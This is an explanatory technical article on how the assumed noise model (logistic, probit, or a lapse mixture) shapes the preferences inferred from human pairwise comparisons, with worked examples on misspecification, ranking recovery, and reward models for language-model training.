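# How the assumed noise model affects preferences learned from human comparisons: logistic links and flexible mixtures

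## How a noise model turns choices into inferred preferences

Preference learning infers what people value from the choices they make. In its most common form, a person sees a series of pairs of options and picks one from each pair. A statistical procedure then looks for a number for each option that would account for these choices. This number, called the option's utility, represents how much the person values it. Companies that build language models collect such comparisons to train their systems, and they call the utility "reward". Engineers also use comparisons to teach robots, and researchers use them to survey moral opinion on questions such as who should receive a donated kidney.

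People do not answer such questions consistently. Someone may pick one option today and the other next week, and a long list of answers will often contain some that no assignment of utilities can satisfy together. The procedure therefore needs a noise model, an assumption about how a person's answers vary for given utilities. The usual assumption is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. If a person picks one option over another eight times in ten, the noise model alone determines how large a difference in utility that implies.

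### From one comparison to a link function

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a comparison from a survey by Boerstler and colleagues, in which two patients need a kidney and only one is available. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life from a transplant.

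A respondent attaches utilities u(A) and u(B) to giving the kidney to patients A and B, and the utility gap is t = u(A) − u(B). A respondent free of noise would pick A whenever t is above zero, however small the gap.

The random-utility model, which *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (2024) traces to work by Marschak in 1959, keeps the idea that people pick what seems best to them and puts the inconsistency into the seeming. On each occasion a random shock shifts each option's utility, and the respondent picks the larger sum. The shocks stand for whatever sways a judgment at that moment, such as mood or a detail that happens to catch the eye. The respondent picks A when

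u(A) + ε(A) ≥ u(B) + ε(B), which is the same as ε(B) − ε(A) ≤ t.

The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that the difference between the two shocks is no larger than the utility gap. The function that gives this probability for every possible utility gap is the cumulative distribution function of the difference. In preference learning it is called the link function, or link, because it turns a utility gap into the probability of choosing the first option. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) states this correspondence for shocks of any distribution, provided that the shocks do not depend on which options are on offer. This condition fails in some of the most important cases.

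*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) defines a link h as a continuous, strictly increasing curve from 0 to 1 that satisfies h(−t) = 1 − h(t). This symmetry means that a utility gap of zero gives even odds and that swapping the two patients' positions on the page makes no difference. The choice probability is then h(βt), where t is the utility gap and the noise scale β sets how steeply the probability rises with that gap, so a high β means few errors.

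### The probit and the logistic link

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone was the first to model choices this way, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He considered an observer who compares specimens of handwriting for excellence, and supposed that each specimen sets off an inner response, which he called the discriminal process. He left open whether this process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because the law did not depend on it. He pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in the law are not proportions of correct judgments, so the method applies to qualities that have no objective measure. He later used it to scale the relative seriousness of offences, as *The Measurement of Value* recounts, which makes it a precursor of the kidney survey.

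In the Thurstone model, the shocks are normal. If they are independent, each with mean zero and variance σ², their difference is normal with variance 2σ², and the probability of choosing A is Φ(t/√(2σ²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the probit link. In *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, Simpson and Gurevych (2019) derive it by averaging the noise-free choice rule over all values of the two shocks. They then set σ² to 0.5, which reduces the formula to Φ(t).

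Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model gives each option a positive strength τ and sets the probability that A beats B at τ(A)/(τ(A) + τ(B)). An option with three times the strength of its rival therefore has a 75% chance of winning. If utility is defined as the logarithm of strength, as in VSNi's documentation for the Genstat package, this probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the logistic link, where t is A's utility minus B's. Adding a noise scale β gives 1/(1 + exp(−βt)).

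Random shocks produce the same curve if they have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−x)). If the shock to A is x, the respondent picks A when the shock to B is at most x + t, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + t))). To average over x, we multiply this probability by the Gumbel density, exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)), and integrate. Substituting s = exp(−x) gives the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−t))) over s from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

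The logistic and probit links give similar choice probabilities when the gap between the options is small, but at large gaps they predict very different rates of picking the worse option. If the links are scaled to have the same slope at zero, with β = 1 for the logistic, a gap of 1 gives A a probability of 0.731 under the logistic link and 0.735 under the probit. At a gap of 2, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.895. At a gap of 5, the logistic link predicts that the respondent will pick the worse option about 67 times in 10,000, while the probit link predicts about 9 times.

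The logistic link became the default partly because it is convenient. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects derivations of the model from different starting points and adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of paired comparisons by an explicit measure of simplicity. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the fields where the method had been used most. These points explain why the model spread, but they are not evidence that human errors follow a logistic curve.

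### From answers to utilities

A survey cannot cover every possible patient, so most methods tie utility to the features of an option. In the linear version, each feature j has a weight w(j), and an option's utility is the weighted sum of its features. The entry *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits A. Springall with this extension. With linear utility, the utility gap between two options depends only on the differences between their features, and the Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* notes that the Bradley-Terry model becomes ordinary logistic regression on those differences.

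Suppose a respondent has answered n questions. Let z(i) be 1 if the respondent picked the first option in question i and 0 otherwise, and let t(i) be the gap that a candidate set of weights implies for that question. If the answers are independent given the utilities, the probability of the whole record is a product with one factor per answer, h(βt(i)) where z(i) is 1 and 1 − h(βt(i)) where it is 0. As a function of the weights, this product is the likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

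log L(w) = Σ [ z(i) log h(βt(i)) + (1 − z(i)) log(1 − h(βt(i))) ].

Maximum likelihood picks the weights that maximize this sum, which are the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With a single pair of options, the estimated gap is the one at which the link equals the observed share of choices. If the respondent picks A eight times out of ten, the gap at which the link equals 0.8 is about 1.39 on the logistic link with β = 1 and about 0.84 on the probit link Φ(t). If the respondent picks A all ten times, the estimate is infinite, because both links stay below 1 at every finite gap.

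A Bayesian learner avoids that by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any answers come in. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood:

p(w given the answers) ∝ p(w) · L(w).

The result is the posterior, which gives a best guess and the uncertainty around it. The noise model determines how far each answer shifts the posterior. Suppose a learner starts with equal probabilities for a gap of +1 and a gap of −1. One pick of A raises the probability of the positive gap to 0.73 if the learner assumes a logistic link with β = 1, and to 0.95 if it assumes β = 3. A higher β means the learner assumes fewer errors, so it draws a stronger conclusion from a single answer, even if that assumption is wrong.

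Simpson and Gurevych put a prior directly on the utility function and approximate the posterior by a normal distribution. Their model then predicts a new choice with probability Φ(m/√(1 + v)), where m and v are the posterior mean and variance of the utility gap between the two options. For a given m, more uncertainty about the gap moves the prediction closer to one half. They chose the probit link because this formula is exact for it, and there is no equally simple formula for the logistic link. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) write in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that maximum likelihood is the traditional way to fit these models and that Bayesian treatments came later.

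### Where the logistic link is in use

Its most prominent application is now language models. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, fit a reward model to their choices, usually with the logistic link, and then train the language model to produce responses with high reward while staying close to a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It defines the reward for a response as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model in training assigns to the response to the probability that the reference model assigns to it. It then adjusts the language model's parameters directly to maximize the logistic likelihood of the human choices. Kallus warns that in such training a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and therefore the finished model's behaviour.

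In robotics, people compare two trajectories and the learner infers a reward that is linear in features of the motion. Stanford's course describes a driving simulator in which the learned behaviour was erratic before any questions, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. Surveys of moral choice collect few comparisons per person. Flanigan and Si consider a few tens plausible and hundreds a burden. They list studies on kidneys, the trolley dilemmas of automated vehicles, the distribution of donated food and the hypothetical allocation of life jackets. With so few answers per person, the inferred preferences depend more on the assumed curve.

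### What choices leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the utility of every option leaves the gaps between options unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. A learner therefore can't infer the absolute level of utility from comparisons, and can set one option's utility, or the average utility, to zero without changing any choice probability.

Comparisons alone cannot separate the scale of the utilities from β, because the link depends only on the product βt. Doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a respondent with strong preferences and a lot of noise looks the same as one with weak preferences and little noise. Each method therefore fixes the scale by convention. Simpson and Gurevych hold the variance of the shocks constant and let the size of the utilities vary. Flanigan and Si require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one.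 They prove that any linear model with nonnegative weights predicts the same choices, and recommends the same decisions, as its normalized version with a suitably adjusted β.

### Measuring success

Keswani and colleagues distinguish two senses of accuracy. A learner can recover the utility function itself or only reproduce the decisions it would lead to. Recovering the function is harder, and whether it is worth the effort depends on how the weights will be used.

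The simplest measure of recovery is the l1 distance, the sum over features of the absolute difference between the learned and true weights. For nonnegative weights that sum to one, it ranges from 0 to 2. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, compares only their direction and equals 1 when the learned weights are in the right proportions. For decisions, one can count the share of pairs that the learned utilities rank correctly, but this treats a mistake between nearly equal options the same as a disastrous one. Regret accounts for the size of the mistake by taking the true utility of the best available option minus the true utility of the option that the learned weights would select. Average regret is the mean over a population of decisions, and worst-case regret is the largest regret that any possible decision could produce. Flanigan and Si divide average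 regret by the average difference in utility between the best and worst available options, and worst-case regret by the largest such difference, so that both are fractions of the utility at stake.

A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose there are two features, each between 0 and 1, with true weights 0.7 and 0.3 and learned weights 0.9 and 0.1. The l1 distance is 0.4, a fifth of its maximum, and anyone who reads the weights as moral importance would be badly misled about the second feature. Yet the cosine similarity is 0.96, and the learned weights misrank a pair only if one option leads on the second feature by between 2.3 and 9 times as much as the other leads on the first. Many random pairs fall outside that band, and average regret is low. But a decision inside the band, whether chosen by an adversary or met by chance, can have a regret of 0.22, more than a fifth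 of the largest possible difference in true value between two options.

Flanigan and Si show that if the l1 distance is at most ε, regret is at most 2ε, because no option's score can then be off by more than ε. Low regret does not guarantee a small l1 distance, however, as their simulations confirm. They drew 40 sets of true weights over five features and had a learner with a logistic link (β = 10) use active learning, choosing questions by how much each answer was likely to teach it. The simulated respondents followed the logistic curve except when the considerations conflicted or hardly mattered, and in those cases they departed from it in one of three ways.

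| Respondent's habit when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the weightiest feature that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favours the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The l1 error was between 14% and 24% of its maximum, while average regret stayed below 3%. Cosine similarity tracked average regret closely because choices depend on the proportions of the weights. Coin-flipping and following the weightiest feature rank in opposite order in the two columns. Flanigan and Si explain that when respondents follow the weightiest feature, the learner still errs towards something they care about, whereas coin flips push the weights in no particular direction and leave errors that can show up in a worst-case decision. Average regret was measured on candidates whose features were drawn uniformly at random, and it could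 be higher in a population with more hard trade-offs.

### Three ways for a noise model to be wrong

Statisticians call a model misspecified when the process that generates the answers is outside the family of processes the learner assumes. A noise model can be misspecified in different ways, with very different consequences.

The mildest error is a wrong scale, where the learner uses the right curve but the wrong β. If the utilities can be rescaled freely, rescaling them compensates for the error and every ranking stays the same. The error distorts the inferred preferences when something else constrains the size of the utilities. Suppose a learner requires the weights to sum to one and fixes β at 10, when 5 would fit the respondent's answers. It can't shrink the utility gaps evenly, so it changes the proportions of the weights instead. A strong prior can have a similar effect. In language-model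 training, the scale of the reward also matters in itself because, as Kallus notes, it determines how far the trained model moves from the reference model, unless the developer fixes that distance in advance.

Rescaling the utilities cannot correct for a wrong curve. Suppose a respondent picks A over B 80% of the time and C over D 99% of the time. The inferred utility gap between C and D is 3.3 times the gap between A and B under the logistic link, but 2.8 times under the probit link. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant leaves these ratios unchanged, so it cannot reconcile the two estimates. Other noise models are also possible. Respondents may lapse, answering inattentively and without regard to the utilities, or the shocks may follow a mixture of several normal distributions.

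The remaining error is noise that depends on more than the utility gap. Flanigan and Si compare two choices involving a runaway trolley. In the first, it will hit either one's mother or a thousand strangers, and in the second, either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. The utility gap may be close to zero in both cases, so a link assigns them the same near-even odds, even though strong considerations conflict in the first and hardly any apply in the second. Keswani and colleagues make a related distinction between response noise, which grows as the utilities get closer, and preference noise, where the respondent's weights vary from one occasion to the next.

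Suppose preference noise makes a respondent's two feature weights vary independently, each normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If A scores 0.2 higher than B on the first feature and the same on the second, the average weighted gap is 0.1 and the respondent picks A 99% of the time. If A scores 1 higher on the first feature and 0.8 lower on the second, the average gap is still 0.1, but the respondent picks A only 65% of the time. A link assigns one probability to each gap, so no link, however flexible, can fit both probabilities.

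## What a wrong curve does to the inferred preferences, even with unlimited data

Suppose the utility gap alone determines how often a respondent picks each option, and the learner's only mistake is assuming the wrong link. More answers average out chance variation but don't correct this mistake. As answers accumulate, maximum likelihood still settles on one set of weights, the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

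Take a question on which the respondent picks the first option with probability p, while the model predicts q. The divergence of the model from the truth is

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. It measures how much lower the model's average log-likelihood per answer is than that of a model that uses the true probability. As the number of answers grows, the log-likelihood per answer approaches the average of p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) over the questions asked. The average divergence equals a constant minus this quantity, and the constant does not depend on the weights, so the weights that maximize the likelihood also minimize the average divergence. Rublík (1995), in *On Consistency of the MLE*, proves the convergence in a general form, and *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* credits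 White (1982) with working out how maximum likelihood behaves when the model may be wrong.

A larger sample can make matters worse, because the learner becomes more certain of the wrong value. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, simulated 1,000 people choosing between two options, with some people choosing more noisily than others, and fitted a logistic model that ignored this variation. The true weights were −2 and 1, but the weights that minimized the divergence were −0.86 and 0.63. In the simulations with the strongest variation, intervals meant to contain the true first weight 80% of the time never contained it. The standard errors usually described as robust to misspecification did not help, since they only measure the scatter around the wrong value. Ignoring differences in noise between people is a different error from assuming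 the wrong curve, but it biases the estimates by the same mechanism.

### How alike the usual curves are

A wrong curve would do little harm if the candidate curves were nearly the same. The logistic and probit links differ mainly at large gaps, and even there the difference in probability is small. With β = 1.702, the logistic link stays within 0.01 of Φ(t) at every gap. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) instead gives the factor that equates the variances of the two noise distributions, π/√3 or about 1.814, which raises the largest difference to about 0.023.

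A difference of 0.01 is negligible when the probability is 0.7 but large when it is 0.998. At t = 3, the logistic curve with β = 1.702 predicts that the respondent picks the worse option 0.60% of the time, compared with 0.135% for the normal curve. At t = 4, the logistic curve predicts about 35 times as many errors as the normal curve.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* notes that logistic and probit fits are usually very similar in practice, citing Chambers and Cox (1967) and Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). In Stern's title, "linear" refers to models in which only the utility gap matters.

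A family of models from Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* helps to explain why. In these models, two players score points at random moments, each at a steady rate, and the first to reach r points wins. The time a player needs has a gamma distribution with shape r. When r = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows without limit it becomes the Thurstone model. The gap between the players is the logarithm of the ratio of their scoring rates. At twice the gap that gives the better player 75% of wins, that player wins 90.0% of matches for r = 1, 90.5% for r = 2 and 91.1% in the limit. It would take a great many matches to tell these figures apart. At three times the gap, the better player loses 3.6%, 2.9% and 2.2% of matches respectively. These figures differ more in relative terms, but such losses are rare.

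Different curves should therefore fit about equally well when the data contain few lopsided pairs, and a similar fit is little evidence about the tails. The standard curve also seems to fail on some data. Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov (2018), in *A New and Flexible Approach to the Analysis of Paired Comparison Data*, estimated the curve from a large set of chess games between computers instead of assuming it, and concluded that the model used by the International Chess Federation does not seem to apply to those games.

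### A perfect fit and a wrong trade

A small example shows how the tails of the curve can affect the inferred preferences. A respondent cares about two features, with true weights 1 and 3, and answers according to the probit link Φ(t), where t is the true utility gap between the options. Each question varies only one feature, by one unit, so the gap is 1 in half of the questions and 3 in the rest. The respondent picks the better option 84.1% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.87% of the time when it is 3.

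A learner who assumes the logistic link with β = 1 looks for weights that reproduce these two frequencies. On the logistic curve, a probability p corresponds to a gap equal to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.67 for 84.1% and 6.61 for 99.87%. With two weights and two frequencies, the fit is exact and the divergence averaged over the questions is zero, so more answers to the same questions could not reveal a problem.

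Since the scale is a convention, only the ratio of the weights matters, and the learner estimates it as 3.96 instead of 3. The learned weights value one unit of the second feature at almost four units of the first, but the respondent would give up only three. When the choice is between 3.5 units of the first feature and one unit of the second, the respondent's true gap is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 in favour of the first, and the respondent chooses it 69% of the time. The learner computes a gap of 3.5 × 1.67 − 6.61 = −0.77, predicts that the respondent will choose the first option only 32% of the time, and wrongly recommends the second.

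The cause is the thin tail of the normal curve. A respondent with normal noise almost never errs at a gap of 3, and a learner that assumes logistic noise can fit such reliability only by inferring a very large gap. If the respondent instead follows the logistic link and the learner assumes the probit, the error is in the opposite direction and the ratio is 2.71.

The harm from a wrong curve depends on the decisions being made. If the features of the options differ by independent normal amounts with equal spread, the learned weights misrank about 2.4% of pairs, all of them close trade-offs. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible regret is about 6% of the greatest difference in true utility between two options. These errors are modest, but more data would not reduce them.

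The result changes if the learner also asks about the awkward trade, with all three kinds of question asked equally often. Two weights can no longer match three frequencies, so maximum likelihood spreads the misfit across the questions by choosing the weights that minimize the average divergence between the true and predicted frequencies.

| Question | True share picking the better option | Logistic fit to the first two questions | Logistic fit to all three |
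|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of the first feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| One unit of the second feature | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.53% |
| 3.5 units of the first against one of the second | 69.1% | 31.7% | 68.8% |
| Ratio of the weights | 3 | 3.96 | 3.05 |

The fit is now slightly wrong everywhere, but its estimate of the trade-off between the two features is much better, and almost right. It more than triples the predicted error rate on the easy question, which worsens the fit only slightly because errors there are rare anyway. Only the questions differ between the two columns; the respondent and the assumed link are the same. A question close to the respondent's point of indifference is especially useful, since every symmetric link gives a probability of one half at a gap of zero. If a respondent splits evenly between three units of the first feature and one of the second, the ratio is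 3 whichever symmetric link is assumed.

### When the direction of the weights survives

For choices among several options, the econometrician Ruud gave conditions in 1983 under which maximum likelihood with a wrong link still finds the right weights up to a common factor. Cramer reports that Ruud admitted the result rested on an assumption too restrictive to apply generally.

Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), allow the true link to be completely arbitrary, provided that the outcome depends on the features only through one weighted sum. For preference learning, the features are the differences x between the two options, and the weighted sum is the true utility gap. Their estimate finds the right weights up to a common factor if three conditions hold:

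1. The learner minimizes a loss that is convex in the predicted gap.
2. The expected loss has a proper minimum.
3. Among questions with the same true gap, the average of any other weighted sum of the feature differences is a linear function of that gap.

Any candidate weights will usually predict different gaps for questions that share the same true gap. The respondent's answers do not vary with these predictions, because the answers depend only on the true gap. Since the loss is convex, replacing the predictions for these questions with their average cannot raise the expected loss. By the third condition, that average is a multiple of the true gap, plus perhaps a constant. So for every candidate, some multiple of the true weights does at least as well, and the minimum must lie among those multiples.

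The logistic loss is convex, and in the two-feature example it has a proper minimum. The third condition fails because the difference in the first feature is not a linear function of the true gap. When the true gap is 1, the question varied the first feature, so the difference in that feature is 1. When the true gap is 3, the question varied the second feature, so the difference in the first is 0. A linear function that is 0 at a gap of 0 and 1 at a gap of 1 would be 3 at a gap of 3.

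Feature differences satisfy the condition if they are drawn from a normal distribution, or from any other elliptically symmetric distribution, whose contours of equal density are ellipses with the same centre and shape. If the same respondent had answered questions with such feature differences, the logistic fit would have returned weights in the ratio 3, even though its tails are wrong. Li and Duan add that under such a design one can still test hypotheses that do not depend on scale, such as that one feature matters three times as much as another, if one corrects the test statistic.

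Cramer ran simulations with such a design. He drew two independent normal features, gave each a true weight of 1, and fitted a logistic model to samples of 3,000 choices with noise of several shapes but equal variance. The average estimate of the first weight was 1.005 with logistic noise, 0.956 with normal noise and 1.028 with a heavy-tailed t distribution. With noise that took just two values, plus or minus 1.81, it fell only to 0.835. The second weight changed almost identically, so the ratio of the two stayed close to 1. This supports the theorem less than it appears to, because the two features had the same distribution and weight, and by symmetry any link would have treated them alike. The simulations do show that the common factor changes rather little.

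Cramer also describes an ordinary case in which noise stops being logistic, when the survey leaves out a feature the respondent cares about and that feature becomes part of the noise. In his simulations, dropping a normally distributed feature with as much variance as the original noise reduced the weight on the remaining feature to 0.66, and dropping a two-valued one reduced it to 0.61. The extra variance alone would have reduced it to 0.70, and the changed shape of the noise accounts for the rest of the drop. The average effect of the remaining feature on the choice probability hardly changed in either case.

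Real questionnaires seldom meet the third condition exactly. A kidney survey uses whole numbers of dependents and years, which violates it. Including both a feature and its square also violates it, and varying one attribute at a time reproduces the example above. The theorem is best read as a reason to vary many features together, over a range without long stretches of obvious questions.

### When the ranking survives

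Many applications need only the order of the options. On a single pair, the logistic loss gets the order right whichever symmetric link produced the answers, because its best predicted gap is the log-odds of the true probability, which is positive exactly when the true gap is. With more than two options, the predicted gaps must also add up, and the log-odds may not. Suppose A is one unit above B, B one above C, and C one above D, so the true gap from A to D is three. Under normal noise, the log-odds are 1.67 for each step, which sum to 5.00, but 6.61 for A against D. No utilities can match all four log-odds, so the fitted utilities are a compromise.

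Only rescaled versions of the assumed link avoid this problem. Oliveira and colleagues state that two curves F and G are equivalent if and only if F(x) = G(κx) for some positive κ, a condition they trace to Yellott (1977).

Even with the wrong curve, the learner ranks the options correctly if it fits a separate utility to each one, without features, and sees every pair equally often. It may still misjudge every distance between them. At the maximum of the logistic likelihood, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals the number it actually won. Expected wins rise with fitted utility, so the fitted order is the order of total wins. Under any increasing true link, a better option wins more often against each common opponent, so the order of total wins is also the true order.

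This guarantee no longer holds when the learner compares some options directly and others only through intermediate options. Suppose A is 3 units above B and C is 3.5 units above B. The learner compares A with B directly, but connects C to B only through a chain with steps of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. With normal noise and a logistic fit, the learner places A 6.61 above B but C only 3 × 1.67 + 0.81 = 5.81 above B, so it wrongly ranks A above C. Direct comparisons between A and C would help, as the third question did in the two-feature example.

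When utility depends on features, the ranking of all possible options is guaranteed to be correct only if the estimated weights have the right proportions, so the conditions of Li and Duan apply here too. The signs of the weights, which show whether each feature counts for or against an option, are easier to learn. Guggisberg derives conditions for recovering them, which he describes as easily satisfied. His distorted estimates of −0.86 and 0.63 have the right signs.

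Some purposes require more than a correct ranking. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) ask an expert which of two values is more plausible and try to reconstruct the expert's whole probability distribution. In their model, utility is the logarithm of the probability density. Doubling all the utilities leaves the ranking unchanged but squares the density. This would narrow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 to one with a standard deviation of 0.71, making the expert appear more certain than they are. Mikkola and colleagues note that exact recovery requires both the right family of noise and the right noise level.

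In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) describe a different obstacle to ranking, which arises in training language models. In classical theory, a model whose training loss approaches the lowest achievable value also ranks pairs of responses correctly, for suitable losses, but this result typically assumes that the model can represent any scoring function. Neural networks are restricted to a smaller class of functions, and Mohri and Zhong argue that for some pairs, such as near-synonyms, every network in the class gives almost equal scores.

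In their proof, all the data is on one such pair, and people always prefer the second response. A network that scores everything zero has nearly the lowest loss in its class, yet its ranking error is 100% if ties count in favour of the first response. So a low loss cannot guarantee a low ranking error for every data distribution. The Bradley-Terry model is strictly false in this example, since no finite reward gap yields a probability of one. But a probit loss would fail in the same way, so the failure comes from the limited range of scores, not the shape of the link.

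Mohri and Zhong prove that requiring a margin, a minimum difference between the scores, restores a guarantee. They propose a version of direct preference optimization in which the margin grows with the difference in meaning between the responses, and they report that it achieves a head-to-head win rate of 58.5%. The worst case is artificial, because people rarely have a unanimous preference between near-synonyms. If they are close to indifferent, a wrong ranking counts as an error but adds almost no regret.

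### How much error a small divergence allows

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two theorems about whether a nearly correct noise model leads to nearly correct preferences. One shows that it does not always do so, and the other is more favourable. They study demonstrations rather than choices between two options: a person acts in an environment, and the learner infers a reward from the actions by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the human model as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the assumed behaviour.

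The negative theorem concerns environments with continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any dataset and any ε above zero, some true human model diverges from the assumed one by less than ε in every situation and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. If the parameters can be arbitrarily far apart, the error can be arbitrarily large. Every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take, so the result does not depend on an unusual dataset.

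The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. A spike in probability over a very narrow range of steering angles hardly affects the divergence, which averages over all angles, but the likelihood is calculated only at the recorded actions, and every one of them has a spike. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice.

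For their positive theorem, Hong and colleagues rule out such spikes by assuming that both the true and the assumed model are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the log-probability of any action, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some c > 0. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average divergence, measured only at the true reward and over the situations the person actually visits. The assumption holds for many natural biases but not all, and they give a simple navigation task that violates it. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, using both simulated biases and data from real people, small divergences did not lead to large reward errors.

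That result does not show how far real people diverge from the assumed model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as shortsightedness or excessive optimism, and had a Bayesian learner treat their errors as random noise. In some cases, the learner's estimate of the reward after seeing the demonstrations was worse than its prior. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if the assumed strength was only roughly right. These findings are consistent with the earlier bound, which is proportional to the divergence and therefore weak when the divergence is large. No link function can represent biases of this kind.

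A bound of the same form is easy to derive for comparisons with unlimited data. Let f(w) be the expected loss per answer (the average negative log-likelihood) at weights w, let w* be the true weights, and let v be the weights that minimize f. If f curves upwards by at least c in every direction, then f(w*) − f(v) is at least c/2 times the squared distance between w* and v. This difference also equals the divergence at w* minus the divergence at v, so it is at most the divergence at w*. The squared error is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence at w*.

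A comparison has only two possible answers, so the spikes of the negative theorem have no direct counterpart here. If the divergence on a question is below ε, the true and assumed probabilities differ by less than √(ε/2). In the tails, however, a tiny difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in utility. For a feature difference of one unit, the logistic loss with β = 1 has curvature q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability. This curvature is 0.20 at a utility gap of 1 but only 0.0013 at a gap of 6.61.

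The two-feature example shows how weak the bound then becomes. Suppose the learner assumes the logistic link with β = 1.702, which puts both curves on a comparable scale. At the true weights of 1 and 3, the average divergence over the two one-feature questions is only 0.0014, but the learned weights are 0.98 and 3.88, a squared error of 0.78 against a bound of 1.4. If each question varied its feature by a third of a unit, the true gaps would be 1/3 and 1, well inside the range where the curves agree. The learned weights would then be 0.94 and 2.94, with a ratio of 3.12 and a squared error of 0.007.

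## Careless answers and the tails of the curve

Careless respondents make more errors on easy questions than the logistic link predicts, whereas the respondents with normal noise in the examples so far made fewer. Under the logistic link with β = 1, the probability of picking the worse option falls to 1.8% at a gap of 4 and to 0.03% at a gap of 8. Someone who clicks without reading picks the worse option half the time at either gap. If 10% of answers are random clicks, the error rate never falls below 5%, however large the gap.

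A few such answers can move the fit a long way because of the shape of the log-loss, the negative log-likelihood of a single answer. Let t be the fitted utility of the option the respondent picked minus that of the other option. With β = 1, the loss is

ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)).

If an answer agrees with a fitted gap of 4, the loss is only 0.018. If it contradicts that gap, the loss is 4.02, and at a fitted gap of 8 it is 8.00. The loss from a contradicting answer grows almost linearly with the fitted gap, and only shrinking the gap reduces it.

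The slope of the loss measures how strongly each answer pulls on the fitted gap. At a gap of 4, one contradicting answer pulls the gap down exp(4), or about 55, times as hard as one agreeing answer pulls it up. When 10% of answers are coin flips, even the easiest pair gets one contradiction for every 19 agreements, and the two pulls balance at a gap of log 19, or 2.94. A logistic fit to a single pair can't exceed that value, whether the true gap is 10 or 100. The probit link penalizes contradictions even more heavily, because its penalty grows roughly with the square of the gap.

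### Three items and one coin flip in ten

Suppose three items have utilities 0, 1 and 4, and 10% of answers are coin flips. The probability of picking the better item is p = 0.05 + 0.9σ(t), where t is the true utility gap between the two items and σ is the logistic curve with β = 1. A learner that ignores these lapses has unlimited data, split equally among the three pairs.

| Pair | True gap | Share picking the better item | Log-odds of that share | Fitted gap |
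|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 | 2.11 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 | 2.92 |

The log-odds of the two shorter gaps add up to 3.17, but those of the longest gap are only 2.65, so the fit is again a compromise. It gets the order right but compresses the spacing unevenly, making the second gap 2.60 times the first instead of 3 times.

The unevenness matters when someone uses the utilities to weigh risks. A respondent who maximizes expected utility would give up the middle item for a lottery between the best and the worst if the chance of the best exceeded 25%. Under the fitted utilities, that threshold is 27.8%.

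If the lapse rate is the same for every question, lapses change only the link, so under the conditions of Li and Duan's theorem a plain logistic fit would still get the ratios of the weights right.

### Adding a lapse rate

The simplest remedy is to mix the logistic curve with a constant. If λ is the share of answers that are coin flips, the probability of choosing the first option is

λ/2 + (1 − λ)/(1 + exp(−βt)).

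The curve now levels off at λ/2 and 1 − λ/2 instead of 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss on a contradicted answer can't exceed −log 0.05, or 3.00. The learner in effect estimates the probability that the answer was a lapse. With β = 1, that probability is 17% if the answer contradicts a gap of 1, 76% for a gap of 4 and 99% for a gap of 8. As it rises, the answer has less influence on what is learned. At a gap of 4, the size of the gradient is 0.24, compared with 0.98 under the plain logistic loss.

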